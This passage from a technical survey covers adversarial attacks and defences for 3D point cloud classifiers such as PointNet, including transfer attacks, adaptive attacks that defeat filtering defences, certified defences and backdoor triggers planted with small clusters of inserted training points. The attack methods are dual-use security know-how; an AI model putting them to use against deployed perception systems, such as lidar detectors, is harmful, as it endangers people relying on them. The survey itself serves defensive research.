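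For 3D objects, *A Deeper Look at 3D Shape Classifiers* (Su, Gadelha and colleagues, 2018) compared point networks with voxel networks, which read a grid of occupied cells, and multiview networks, which read rendered images of the object. Small changes to the input easily fooled the voxel and multiview networks, while the point networks withstood changes in point position better. Xiang, Qi and Li object that the study reused existing attack algorithms and that its attack on PointNet was not effective. Their own 100% success rate in attacking PointNet supports the objection. The study therefore shows that PointNet resists a simple attack better than the other two types do, but it does not show how the three compare under equally strong attacks.

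### Transfer between classifiers

PointNet is much more robust against an attacker who lacks access to the model. Xiang, Qi and Li computed adversarial clouds on one PointNet and tested them on four other classifiers. The classifiers assigned the intended class to hardly any of the clouds, so the rates below count any wrong label.

| Victim | Shifted points | Added points (Hausdorff) | Three clusters | Three aeroplanes |
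|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 3.9% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 9.6% |
| DGCNN | 1.9% | 6.8% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| PointNet with augmented training data | 3.0% | 4.0% | 46.5% | 34.5% |
| PointNet with other starting weights | 5.5% | 7.4% | 48.3% | 39.2% |

In the last row, the victim has the same architecture as the attacked network but different random starting weights. Shifted points fooled it only 5.5% of the time, probably because the two networks have different critical points. Training from different starting weights makes the 1,024 channels learn different functions, so different points supply the maxima. The attack makes small movements that matter for the first network's critical points, and many of them have little effect on the second network's global feature.

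Clusters occupy empty space, like stray outliers, and any PointNet trained only on clean objects is sensitive to outliers. This would explain why clusters transfer well from one PointNet to another but poorly to PointNet++, which groups nearby points before pooling. Xiang, Qi and Li did not test this explanation and attribute the low transfer rates to unspecified properties of 3D models.

Whether an attack also fools a second classifier depends partly on the attack method. A search for the smallest successful change stops just past the first classifier's decision boundary, so a slightly different boundary in the second classifier is enough to make the attack fail. Liu, Yu and Su found that 30.6% of successful one-step attacks on PointNet also fooled PointNet++, compared with 14.7% of successful ten-step attacks, which fit PointNet more closely.

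Zhang and colleagues got a much larger effect from momentum, which adds up the directions of all earlier steps. Ordinary steps computed on PointNet lowered DGCNN's accuracy only from 88.6% to 87.0%, while steps with momentum lowered it from 90.1% to 4.8%. However, they limited the average distance per point to 0.03, which would let 30 of 1,024 points move a full object radius while the rest stay still. Later studies that limit every point's movement report far lower attack success rates.

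Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues (2019), in *AdvPC*, designed an attack specifically to transfer. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a cloud and rebuilds it, and trained it on ordinary objects so that it tends to remove unnatural detail. Their attack minimises

(1 − γ) · loss(F(X′)) + γ · loss(F(G(X′))),

where F is the attacked classifier, G the autoencoder, X′ the altered cloud and γ a weight between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the classifier is wrong. The altered cloud must therefore fool the classifier both directly and after reconstruction, which favours changes that depend on the shape of the object over changes that exploit one network's quirks. Hamdi and colleagues report gains of up to 40% in transfer success over earlier attacks.

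Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*, measured several transfer attacks under the same L∞ limit of 0.18. They computed all the attacks on PointNet and tested them on DGCNN, the transformer PCT and PointMamba, a recent network built from state-space layers.

| Attack computed on PointNet | DGCNN | PCT | PointMamba |
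|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting attack of Xiang, Qi and Li | 1.4% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| AdvPC | 22.4% | 16.3% | 29.0% |
| AOF, which alters the coarse shape (2022) | 29.4% | 25.7% | 36.5% |
| PF-Attack, which splits the change into random parts (2023) | 24.8% | 23.4% | 38.2% |

The perturbation limit is large, since neighbouring points in a normalised ModelNet40 cloud are only about 0.05 apart. Increasing it to 0.45 raised PF-Attack's success rate on PointMamba to 48.5% but barely changed the rates of AdvPC and AOF. Attacks transfer more easily on the real scans of ScanObjectNN, where AOF fooled DGCNN on 44.8% of objects at the lower limit.

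Tang, Liu and colleagues report that their attack, CoSA, outperforms these. It describes each object as a mixture of a few typical shapes from its class and alters those shapes only along a small number of shared directions. This restriction makes the attack less able to exploit details of one network.

*Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) also reports a clear gain over earlier attacks, with an exceptionally high success rate when adversarial examples made on PointNet are used against PointConv, a convolutional point network. The paper suggests that the two networks may have similar weaknesses.

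Small differences between published transfer rates mean little, because papers report different rates for the same attack. *Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) lists a rate of 6.8% from PointNet to DGCNN for the shifting attack of Xiang, Qi and Li, while Tang, Liu and colleagues measured 1.4% at the same limit. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) reports that the attack transfers between networks at about 3% or less.

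### Points that a gradient attack cannot see

Liu, Yu and Su attribute part of the difference between point clouds and images to how max pooling affects gradients. A point that is not critical has a gradient of zero, so a gradient attack does not move it. These hidden points still trace the object's shape. When a defender deletes the points that the attack moved, the hidden points supply the maxima instead, and the network can often recover the correct label.

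From this, Liu, Yu and Su conclude that point cloud networks are inherently more robust than image networks. Their argument explains why a defender can undo many attacks, which the next section covers, but the lack of gradients at some points gives an undefended PointNet little protection. The points that do have gradients determine the output, so an attacker can perturb those. As they move, other points become critical and gain gradients, which a multi-step attack can then use. Liu, Yu and Su also take the success of small changes as a sign that PointNet and PointNet++ place objects too close to their decision boundaries.

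### Removing points and moving only a few

An attacker can also remove points. Zhang and colleagues rank the critical points by how much the score of the true class would fall without each one, delete the most important, and rank the rest again. Deleting 20 of 1,024 points this way lowered PointNet's accuracy from 89.2% to 83.9%, and deleting 100 lowered it to 69.3%. Deleting another 100 lowered it by less than two more percentage points. Removing points is a weaker attack than shifting them because neighbouring points often replace the deleted ones.

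*Less Is More* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares several attacks that change only part of the cloud. Its tests on ModelNet40 include Point Transformer (2021) and Mamba3D (2024), a state-space network. SCP is the paper's own attack, and MiniPert is an earlier one that chooses which points to move and how far at the same time. The brackets give the number of points changed.

| Attack | PointNet | DGCNN | Point Transformer | Mamba3D |
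|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing critical points | 21.7% (50) | 8.9% (86) | 12.8% (114) | 7.5% (97) |
| Removing the most influential points | 60.5% (200) | 46.2% (200) | 37.3% (200) | 51.1% (200) |
| Adding sticks | 83.7% (210) | 73.7% (500) | 61.6% (500) | 74.9% (500) |
| Moving a few points, MiniPert | 89.4% (36) | 73.6% (138) | 54.7% (207) | 73.3% (74) |
| Moving a few points, SCP | 100% (34) | 100% (62) | 100% (52) | 100% (49) |

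PointNet is among the best networks when points are missing at random, but it is the easiest of these four to fool when an attacker chooses which points to change. Every attack in the table except SCP, which always succeeds, has its highest success rate on PointNet, usually with fewer changed points than on the other networks.

Liu, Yu and Su saw the same pattern with an attack that takes ten steps and moves one point a large distance in each. It fooled PointNet on 56.4% of objects and PointNet++ on 9.8%. They attribute the difference to the local groups in PointNet++, which let it ignore points that have moved far away. In PointNet, a single point can set the maximum in many channels wherever it is.

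### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Sparse and cooperative perturbation (SCP), by Tang, Hao and colleagues, starts from the 256 points with the largest gradients and looks for a subset whose movements reinforce each other. It adds a point only if the subset's matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss stays positive definite, to within a small tolerance. The loss then curves upwards in every direction, so a weighted mixture of several movements has a lower loss than the weighted average of their separate losses. The attacker wants a low loss, so the selection rule is useful, although the paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.

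SCP fooled PointNet on 87.8% of ModelNet40 objects by moving two points, on 98.0% by moving five, and on 100% by moving about 30. When fewer points move, they have to move further, and the Hausdorff distance for two points was about 19 times that for the full set. The paper has no test with the same number of points chosen by gradient size alone, so it is unclear how much the curvature rule contributes.

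Attacks that move nearly all the points also reached 100% on all four networks, so success rates no longer separate the architectures, though the size of the change needed still does to some extent. SI-Adv, an attack from 2022, needed an average Chamfer distance of 0.00029 on PointNet, 0.00057 on Mamba3D, 0.00089 on DGCNN and 0.00135 on Point Transformer. The order varies by attack. IFGM, a simpler gradient method, needed a smaller change on Mamba3D and Point Transformer than on PointNet.

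Tang, Hao and colleagues also tried SCP on physical objects. They restricted the chosen points to one small region, 3D-printed that region as a patch and attached it to a printed copy of the object. They then scanned the patched objects, and PointNet misclassified the examples they show, although it had recognised the same objects without the patch.

Topo-ADV, an attack by Nampoothiry and colleagues, targets a shape's topology, meaning its separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. Persistent homology, a standard technique, records the scales at which these features appear and vanish in a point cloud. The attack converts this record into a differentiable quantity, so the search can change the topology while also pushing the classifier towards a wrong label and keeping the surface smooth. Each point may move by up to 0.55.

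Topo-ADV fooled PointNet on 99.86% and DGCNN on 100% of ModelNet40 objects, and both networks on 100% of ScanObjectNN objects. The study attacked only these two networks, and the shifting attack from 2018 also reached 100% on both in the same ModelNet40 comparison. The topological part of Topo-ADV adds little to the success rate, since the attack fooled PointNet on 99.19% of objects with the misclassification term alone. When Nampoothiry and colleagues computed the attack on PointNet and used it against DGCNN, at the smaller limit of 0.18, it succeeded on 22.9% of objects, slightly less than the 24.8% they list for PF-Attack.

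## Defences against adversarial perturbation

A defender can clean each cloud before the classifier processes it, train the classifier on attacked clouds, or change the prediction procedure to one that provably limits what an attacker can achieve. Most published defences work well against the attacks they were designed to stop, but some that looked strong have failed completely against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence.

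### Removing outliers

Attacks that shift or add points often leave some of them off the object's surface, unusually far from their neighbours. Statistical outlier removal deletes such points. For each point xᵢ, the filter computes dᵢ, the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours. It then takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these values over the whole cloud and keeps only the points with

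dᵢ < μ + ασ.

Suppose nine of ten points have dᵢ = 0.05, and an attacker has pulled the tenth away so that its dᵢ is 0.25. Then μ is 0.07 and σ is 0.06. With α = 1.1, a common setting, the threshold μ + ασ is 0.136, so the filter deletes the tenth point and keeps the rest.

The filter suits PointNet because, once it removes the displaced points, the points the attack left in place can supply the maxima. But it can miss changes that do not isolate any point. If an attacker moves every point slightly, all the distances change together and few points stand out. With k = 2, the usual setting, three added points close together also pass, since each has two near neighbours.

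*DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) combines this filter with PU-Net, an upsampling network that turns the remaining points into a denser cloud of 2,048 points that should follow the object's surface. PU-Net's training loss penalises points that lie far from the surface and points that crowd together. An ordinary classifier then labels the denser cloud.

On PointNet, DUP-Net undid 83.8% of attacks that shifted points and 50.0% of attacks that added points under a Hausdorff distance penalty. It undid only 9.0% of attacks that deleted 200 points, because neither its denoising nor its upsampling can reliably restore a missing part of the object.

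Zhou and colleagues also argued that the filter is hard to attack because it is not differentiable. It either keeps a point or deletes it, so an attacker cannot compute how moving a point slightly would change that decision.

### Adaptive attacks on DUP-Net and GvG-PointNet++

Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, showed that an attacker does not need the gradient of that decision. Their attack repeats three steps:

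1. Run the filter on the current cloud and record which points it keeps.
2. Treat that selection as fixed, and compute gradients through the upsampling network and the classifier for the points that remain.
3. Move those points a small distance and start again.

The table gives the share of objects classified correctly after targeted attacks on three versions of the system.

| Attack computed on | PointNet alone | PointNet with upsampling | Full DUP-Net | Mean L2 size of the change |
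|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.3% | 87.5% | 86.3% | 0 |
| PointNet alone | 0.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| PointNet with upsampling | 2.3% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| Full DUP-Net | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.62 |

The second row uses the same kind of test as the original DUP-Net paper, in which the attacker ignores the defence. When the attack included the filter, DUP-Net's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 0%. The defence forced the attacker to make changes about twice as large, but an L2 size of 1.62 spread evenly over 1,024 points is only about 0.05 per point, on objects whose coordinates run from −1 to 1.

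Projected gradient descent (PGD), an even simpler attack, also worked against DUP-Net. It repeatedly moves the points in the direction that raises the classifier's error, while keeping each point's movement within a fixed limit ε. PGD cut DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4% with ε = 0.01 and to 0.8% with ε = 0.05. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the upsampling network's sensitivity to small movements of many points.

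Sun and colleagues also broke GvG-PointNet++, a modified PointNet++ in which each local group of points predicts where the object's centre is. The network ignores any group whose prediction is too far off, on the assumption that an attacker has tampered with it. The original test used an attack that only tried to raise the classification error. Sun and colleagues attacked the centre predictions, so that the network discarded the groups needed for classification. With ε = 0.05, this cut accuracy to 0%, while the original type of attack cut it to 5.4%.

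### Adversarial training and the pooling function

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training process. At each step, a program computes an attack on the current network and then adjusts the parameters θ so that the network labels the attacked clouds correctly. The aim is to minimise the average over the training data of

max over allowed changes δ of loss( f_θ(x + δ), y ),

where x is a cloud and y its correct label. Because this method adds no filter or other obstacle to the attacker's gradients, an ordinary white-box attack is already a meaningful test of it.

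Sun and colleagues adversarially trained PointNet on ModelNet40, using seven PGD steps per attack and limiting each point's movement to ε = 0.05. They tested it against 200 PGD steps under the same limit, and repeated the experiment with other pooling functions in place of max pooling.

| Pooling function | Accuracy on clean clouds | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% |
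| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| Attention (PMA) | 73.9% | 25.4% |
| Sorting (FSPool) | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| Sorting (SoftPool) | 79.8% | 30.1% |
| Sorting (DeepSym) | 82.7% | 33.6% |

Max pooling limits adversarial training because it passes the gradient in each channel to a single point. In a cloud of 1,024 points, the other 1,023 values in that channel do not affect the update. The network therefore learns only from the points that are critical in the current attacked cloud, and a different attack can make other points critical.

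Sun and colleagues found that PGD needs many more steps to raise the error of a median-pooled network. Adversarial training with seven steps therefore uses only weak attacks, and the 200-step test finds much stronger ones. This explains how median pooling can have the best clean accuracy in the table and the worst accuracy under attack. It also shows why a test with few steps can make a classifier look robust.

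Sum pooling gives every point the same weight, so gradients reach all of them, but the result distinguishes objects less well. Attention pooling learns a weight for each point, but most versions apply the same weight to all of the point's channels and perform about as well as sum pooling.

Pooling by sorting is more flexible than taking the maximum or the sum. It arranges the values in each channel from largest to smallest, which removes any dependence on the order of the points, and then combines them with learned weights. For a channel with the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, weights of (1, 0, 0) give the maximum, 0.7, and weights of (1, 1, 1) give the sum, 1.4. Weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) would give 0.54, and all three points would receive a gradient. Sun and colleagues designed DeepSym, which replaces the fixed weights with a small five-layer network that all channels share. It takes 3.1 milliseconds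 per object, compared with 2.2 for max pooling.

When trained with 20 PGD steps per attack, which takes more computation, DeepSym reached 47.0% accuracy under attack. This is the paper's headline figure, but it is not comparable with the figures in the table. With the same 20-step training, SoftPool reached 40.5% and max pooling 18.5%. DeepSym's accuracy is 13.4 percentage points higher than in the table and max pooling's only 2.4 points higher, but the stronger training attacks may not be the only reason, because Sun and colleagues also removed random rotations from the training data in these experiments, which makes the task easier and improves the results.

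Even the best of these networks misclassifies more than half of the attacked objects, and the result covers only small movements of existing points. Training on one attack may not help against others. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *3D-ANC*, fine-tuned PointNet on a mixture of clean clouds and clouds from an iterative gradient attack. Accuracy against that attack rose from 1.6% to 15.1%, but accuracy after an attacker deleted 200 points fell from 65.0% to 36.3%. Averaged over five attacks, the fine-tuned network's accuracy was 25.3%, compared with 39.5% for the original. Fine-tuning is a milder procedure than training against fresh attacks throughout, so full adversarial training may not fail in the same way.

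### Certificates for a limited number of changed points

A certified defence includes a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the prediction. Its certified accuracy is the share of test objects that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof holds at that limit. If the proof is correct, no later attack can lower this figure.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, obtain such a proof by dividing the cloud into many small ones and taking a vote:

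1. Write the coordinates of each point as a string of characters and apply a hash function, which turns the string into a large, seemingly random number.
2. Use that number to assign the point to one of m sub-clouds. The standard setting is m = 400.
3. Classify each non-empty sub-cloud separately, and predict the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

A point's sub-cloud depends only on its own coordinates. Adding or deleting a point therefore changes one sub-cloud and at most one vote. Moving a point changes at most two, because the point may leave one sub-cloud and enter another. If the winning class has M₁ votes and the runner-up has M₂, the prediction is safe, up to the tie rule, for any number of changed points t with

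t ≤ (M₁ − M₂) / 2τ,

where τ is 1 for added or deleted points and 2 for moved points. The factor of 2 is there because one changed vote can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up.

For example, if 300 sub-clouds vote for "chair", 80 for "stool" and 20 for other classes, "chair" leads by 220 votes. No attacker can change the result by adding or deleting up to 110 points, or by moving up to 55. If ties go to "stool", these numbers fall to 109 and 54.

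The proof makes no assumption about the classifier that casts the votes, and no larger certificate is possible without one. But the classifier needs to recognise objects from very few points, so Zhang and colleagues get their best results by training it on sub-clouds. A customer who cannot retrain the classifier can instead add a network that completes each sub-cloud before classification.

On ModelNet40, PointCert had a certified accuracy of 79% against attackers who could add, delete or move up to 50 points in any combination. Two earlier methods, one that adds random noise to the cloud and one that votes over random samples of it, could not certify any predictions at that limit. Their guarantees are also probabilistic, so a small share of their certificates may be wrong, while PointCert's always hold.

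These clouds had 10,000 points each, so 50 points are 0.5% of the object, and each of the 400 sub-clouds held about 25 points. At the standard ModelNet40 setting of 1,024 points, keeping about 25 points in each sub-cloud would allow only about 40 sub-clouds. Even a unanimous vote would then certify robustness to at most 20 added or deleted points, or 10 moved ones.

PointCert's certificate holds only if the attacker changes a limited number of points, however far those points move. Even a tiny change to a coordinate gives a point a new hash value, so an attacker who shifts every point by 0.001 can move points throughout the cloud into different sub-clouds. The certificate does not cover such an attack, and many of the shifting attacks on PointNet move nearly all the points.

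### Certificates for small movements of all points

Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025) aim to cover this case with FreqCert, a method they present in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. FreqCert also takes a vote over parts of the cloud, but it groups the points by frequency instead of by a hash.

FreqCert builds a graph by linking each point to its nearest neighbours. The eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix are patterns over the points, and the low-frequency ones vary slowly between neighbours. For each point, FreqCert finds which of the 128 lowest-frequency patterns is strongest there. It divides these frequencies into 32 bands and draws 128 points for each band, favouring points whose strongest frequency is near the middle of the band. A classifier labels each of the 32 samples, and FreqCert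 outputs the majority label.

FreqCert certifies a prediction against any change whose total L2 size is within a limit. According to the proof, a small change moves few points into another band and so alters few of the samples, which leaves the majority vote the same. On ModelNet40, FreqCert reports non-zero certified accuracy up to a limit of about 0.12.

That limit is small, allowing each of 1,024 points to move less than 0.004 if the perturbation is spread evenly. The attack that reduced undefended PointNet to 0% accuracy in the DUP-Net experiment had an average L2 size of 0.77, more than six times the limit.

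The proof also has a serious gap. It bounds which points belong to each sample and then assumes that the votes stay the same. But a sample can contain the same points after an attack has moved them, so the classifier receives different coordinates and may give a different label. Shifting attacks succeed this way. PointCert avoids this problem because a sub-cloud that no changed point enters or leaves is identical to the original.

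A second error is easier to repair. One step uses the inequality 2x + x² < x/2 for x below 1/4, but the inequality is false for every positive x. A limit less than half as large would fix that step but would not close the first gap, so the certified figures are not yet guarantees.

FreqCert may still be useful as an ordinary defence. Under a PGD attack with an L2 limit of 1.25, PointNet with FreqCert classified 78.9% of objects correctly, compared with 74.8% for DUP-Net. But the attack seems to have been weak, because Sun and colleagues cut DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4% with PGD at ε = 0.01, which allows an L2 change of at most about 0.55. Zhou and colleagues do not describe an attack that takes FreqCert's sampling and voting into account.

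A different approach, from 2021 certification work, avoids this gap by calculating bounds on the network's values directly, from the moved points' coordinates through to the class scores.

### PWAVEP

Recent attacks are designed to keep the altered surface looking natural, so they produce fewer outliers for a filter to remove. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PWAVEP* that these attacks instead leave a trace in the high frequencies. For a fixed total amount of movement, high-frequency changes, which alternate between neighbouring points, are less noticeable than changes that bend the whole shape, so an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed will tend to use them.

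PWAVEP uses a wavelet transform to measure how strong each range of frequencies is around each point. It scores each point by how strongly its high-frequency components affect the classifier's error, measured against the classifier's own predicted label, and by how far its average distance to its neighbours differs from the average for the cloud. PWAVEP deletes the 1% of points with the highest scores. For the next 9%, it removes the most influential high-frequency component and rebuilds the cloud from the rest. It requires no training and no change to the classifier.

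The table shows PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 under five attacks designed to be hard to notice. The low-pass filter removes the high frequencies from the whole cloud.

| Defence | Eidos | GeoA3 | GSDA | HiT-ADV | SI-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Outlier removal | 75.5% | 62.3% | 69.4% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Low-pass filter | 82.4% | 70.6% | 78.1% | 60.1% | 68.4% |
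| PWAVEP | 83.8% | 80.2% | 76.9% | 66.5% | 75.5% |

PWAVEP lowers accuracy on clean clouds by only about one percentage point. A simple low-pass filter defends almost as well as PWAVEP against several attacks and better against GSDA, which supports the claim that these attacks rely on high frequencies.

The attacker in these tests has full access to the classifier, but the main paper reports no attack that accounts for the purification step. Such an attack looks feasible, because once PWAVEP has selected its points, the rest of the procedure is a fixed linear filter. An attacker could hold the selection constant and compute gradients through the defence, as Sun and colleagues did with DUP-Net. An attacker could also perturb the low frequencies. The change would be easier to notice, but attacks that alter an object's coarse shape already exist, and the table includes none of them.

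### 3D-ANC

Huang and colleagues retrain the classifier so that its classes lie further apart. They replace PointNet's last layer with one vector per class, arranged so that the angle between every two vectors is equal and as large as possible. For 40 classes, this angle is about 91.5° (its cosine is −1/39). They train the network to align each object's feature vector with the vector of its class.

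3D-ANC adapts this arrangement to point clouds in two ways. It lets the whole set of class vectors rotate during training, which helps because some ModelNet40 classes have over ten times as many examples as others. It also adds a loss that pushes each object's features away from the most similar wrong class, for example a desk's features away from the table class. At test time, it runs statistical outlier removal before classification.

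| Attack | PointNet | PointNet with 3D-ANC | DGCNN | DGCNN with 3D-ANC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient steps | 1.6% | 80.2% | 0.0% | 84.3% |
| Shifting points | 64.4% | 79.8% | 34.6% | 84.2% |
| Adding points | 48.7% | 75.6% | 27.4% | 69.9% |
| Deleting 200 points | 65.0% | 80.4% | 69.6% | 84.6% |
| AdvPC | 17.6% | 77.9% | 4.3% | 81.3% |
| GeoA3 | 8.1% | 55.3% | 4.8% | 31.9% |
| Shape-invariant attack | 18.7% | 53.0% | 2.5% | 28.4% |

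Across the first five attacks, DGCNN's average accuracy rises from 27.2% to 80.9%, while the best competing defence reaches 46.9%. Clean accuracy also rises slightly, from 88.9% to 90.9%. The gains are smaller against attacks that preserve the surface. On DGCNN, a diffusion model that cleans the input does much better against GeoA3, at 61.4%.

Some of the attacks in this comparison were weak. The shifting attack left undefended PointNet with 64.4% accuracy, although Xiang, Qi and Li's original version succeeded every time. Huang and colleagues used an untargeted version with a fixed penalty weight, which may explain the difference.

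The paper does not report an adaptive attack. The near-constant accuracy of about 80% could mean that the classes are well separated, or that the new last layer and loss leave the standard attacks without useful gradients. An attack that models the outlier filter and moves an object's features directly towards those of another class would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Multimodal prompt distillation

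Gu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models*, start from a large pretrained network that represents point clouds, images and text in a common space. They learn ten extra input vectors, called prompts, for the point cloud part and three for the text part, without retraining the network.

Three fixed or partly fixed models guide the training. An image network processes depth images of the object, in which small changes to the points often disappear. A text network represents the class names, and a stronger point cloud network processes the clean object. Training uses a model's guidance on an object only if that model's top predictions include the correct class. The defence keeps only the prompts after training, so it adds almost no computation.

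Gu and colleagues tested the method on ModelNet40 with eight white-box attacks. Average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 65.9% for adversarial training and 21.1% for the pretrained network without a defence. Clean accuracy was 90.5%. On the real scans of ScanObjectNN, the method averaged 67.4% under attack, compared with 64.2% for adversarial training, but adversarial training was more accurate on clean scans (83.5% compared with 78.8%).

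The comparison with methods that clean the input is less informative because Gu and colleagues applied those methods to the pretrained network, which classified only 71.0% of clean ModelNet40 objects correctly. Cleaning the input could hardly have raised its accuracy to near 90%.

The main paper reports no attack designed specifically against the prompts. An ordinary white-box attack is a better test here than for DUP-Net, since the defence has no separate cleaning step. But the paper's own results suggest that its white-box attacks were not strong enough. The same attacks, computed on a different network and transferred, did more damage:

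| Attack on ModelNet40 | Accuracy, white-box | Accuracy, transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Adding points (Chamfer) | 81.4% | 73.1% |
| Adding points (Hausdorff) | 68.3% | 54.6% |
| AOF | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| AdvPC | 40.0% | 26.4% |
| Average of all eight | 72.6% | 65.7% |

An attacker with full access to a classifier can also use any transfer attack, so the best white-box attack should do at least as much damage under the same limits. Unless the transferred clouds were perturbed more, a stronger white-box attack must exist, and the true accuracy against such an attacker is below 72.6%. Adversarial training shows the same pattern, with 65.9% accuracy under white-box attacks and 62.4% under transferred ones.

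## Backdoors planted with a cluster of inserted points

Defences against adversarial perturbation assume that nobody has tampered with the classifier's training data. In 2021, Xiang and colleagues planted backdoors in PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN with 15 altered training objects among 8,843 clean ones.

### The trigger and the attacker's position

The trigger is a small cluster of points that the attacker adds to an object,

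V = { uᵢ + c : i = 1, …, n′ },

where the vectors uᵢ give the cluster's shape and c gives its location. An object X with the trigger becomes X ∪ V. The attacker uses the same c for every object, both in the poisoned training samples and at test time.

Xiang and colleagues also considered deleting or shifting points. Both depend on the points an object already has, so the same change is hard to apply to every object. An added cluster can also represent something real, such as a ball that a pedestrian carries or the stray points that a scanner records from vehicle exhaust.

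The attacker is one of several data suppliers, cannot influence the training process, and never sees the clean data that others contribute. The attack requires only a way to contribute samples and a separate dataset from the same distribution as the victim's. The attacker trains a surrogate classifier on this dataset and uses it to plan the trigger.

In the experiments, the attacker had 1,000 ModelNet40 clouds or 200 KITTI clouds and always used a PointNet as the surrogate. The attacker's and victim's data came from the same dataset, so the setup guaranteed the same-distribution assumption. An attacker whose data came from a different scanner might do worse.

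### Choosing the location

The cluster has to sit where the victim will easily learn to associate it with the target class t. It also has to stay near the object, because software that cuts an object out of a street scan keeps only what lies inside the bounding box. Xiang and colleagues turned these two requirements into a search for the c that minimises

the average over X of d(c, X),

subject to

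the average over X of p(t | X ∪ {c}) ≥ ε₀ + ε.

X ranges over the attacker's own objects of the source class, and d(c, X) is the distance from c to the nearest point of X. p is the surrogate's probability for the target class, and ε₀ is the average of p before the attacker adds anything, usually close to zero. The search places a single point at c instead of the whole cluster. This is reasonable for PointNet because a compact cluster has nearly the same effect as one point.

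The search starts from a random position and takes 3,000 gradient steps. It puts more weight on distance whenever the probability condition holds, and more weight on probability otherwise. It keeps the closest location that met the condition, and the attacker repeats the search from ten starting positions.

Xiang and colleagues set the margin ε to only 0.02, so the added point has to raise the average probability of the target class by two percentage points, which is far too little to change most labels. The same small change can push a group of images from one class into another. In point clouds, however, even a moderately large ε may be met only at locations far from the object, where the bounding box would cut off the cluster. This is consistent with how hard it is to evade a classifier with one compact cluster.

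The margin can be small because the surrogate does not have to misclassify the poisoned samples. The search only has to find a direction in which they already lean towards the target class, and training on the false labels then makes the classifier associate the cluster with that class. For a chair-to-toilet attack, Xiang and colleagues tried margins from 0.005 to 0.2. Larger margins moved the cluster steadily away from the chair and generally raised the success rate, but even the smallest gave 89%.

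### Results on ModelNet40 and KITTI

Xiang and colleagues chose nine pairs of source and target classes. Seven came from ModelNet40, including chair to toilet, vase to curtain and airplane to wardrobe, and the other two were human to vehicle and vehicle to human on KITTI. For each pair, they made four versions of the trigger with different shapes, which gave 36 attacks. They trained all three architectures on each poisoned dataset. The attacker contributed 15 samples on ModelNet40 (0.17% of the training set) and 30 on KITTI, where the victim had 1,800 clean samples.

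Every attack succeeded on at least 87% of test objects from the source class, on every architecture. Clean accuracy on ModelNet40 was on average within about half a percentage point of the accuracy of classifiers trained without poison, and the largest single drop was 1.3 points. In a further test on three class pairs, eight poisoned samples were enough for a success rate above 80%.

The KITTI results are less impressive than they look. The KITTI clouds had only 256 points before subsampling, so a 32-point trigger made up about 11% of the cloud, compared with 1.5% on ModelNet40. The classifier also had only two classes. Xiang and colleagues motivate the attack with a pedestrian carrying a ball, but they added all the points by computer and did not scan a real object.

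By comparison, Xiang and colleagues' transferred evasion attacks, which used the same surrogate and the same number of added points, succeeded on average on 9% of objects against PointNet++ and 18% against DGCNN. They almost never worked on KITTI. The comparison somewhat favours the backdoor, because the evasion method was early and not designed to transfer. Later transfer attacks do better, but usually still fail on more than half of objects.

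### Location and shape

The four trigger shapes were 32 evenly spaced points on a sphere, 32 random points on a sphere, 32 random points inside a ball, and random points on half a sphere, which imitates the side of a ball that faces a scanner. The attacker fixed the radius of the evenly spaced sphere at 0.04. For the other three, the attacker searched for a radius that spaced the trigger's points about as far apart as the object's own. The table gives average success rates over the seven ModelNet40 pairs. The last three columns show the rates when the defender runs DUP-Net's outlier filter before classification.

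| Trigger shape | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointNet, filtered | PointNet++, filtered | DGCNN, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, evenly spaced | 94.0% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 29.4% |
| Sphere, random | 96.0% | 96.9% | 93.9% | 93.6% | 92.0% | 88.7% |
| Ball, random | 94.9% | 96.9% | 96.1% | 93.5% | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| Half sphere, random | 96.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 86.6% | 87.4% | 86.4% |

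Without the filter, the choice of shape changes the success rate by only about three percentage points, even though the random shapes differ from one object to the next. The victim model evidently learns the cluster's location rather than its shape.

To test whether location matters, Xiang and colleagues repeated the chair-to-toilet attack 50 times, each with a random location c at the same average distance from the chairs as the optimised one. The optimised location gave 94.0%. All 50 random locations did worse, some much worse, but the best reached 91.0%. The search therefore makes the attack reliable, although an attacker may also succeed with a random location.

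The cluster's shape may matter more for detectors, which locate objects in a whole laser scan instead of labelling one object at a time. *Mirage* (2026) uses a dense sphere of 250 points as its trigger. In one example scan from KITTI, the sphere made a detector report a car where there was a cyclist. With a box of 250 points in a car's proportions instead, the detector still identified the cyclist correctly. A single scan is weak evidence about shape in general.

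### How trigger points become critical points

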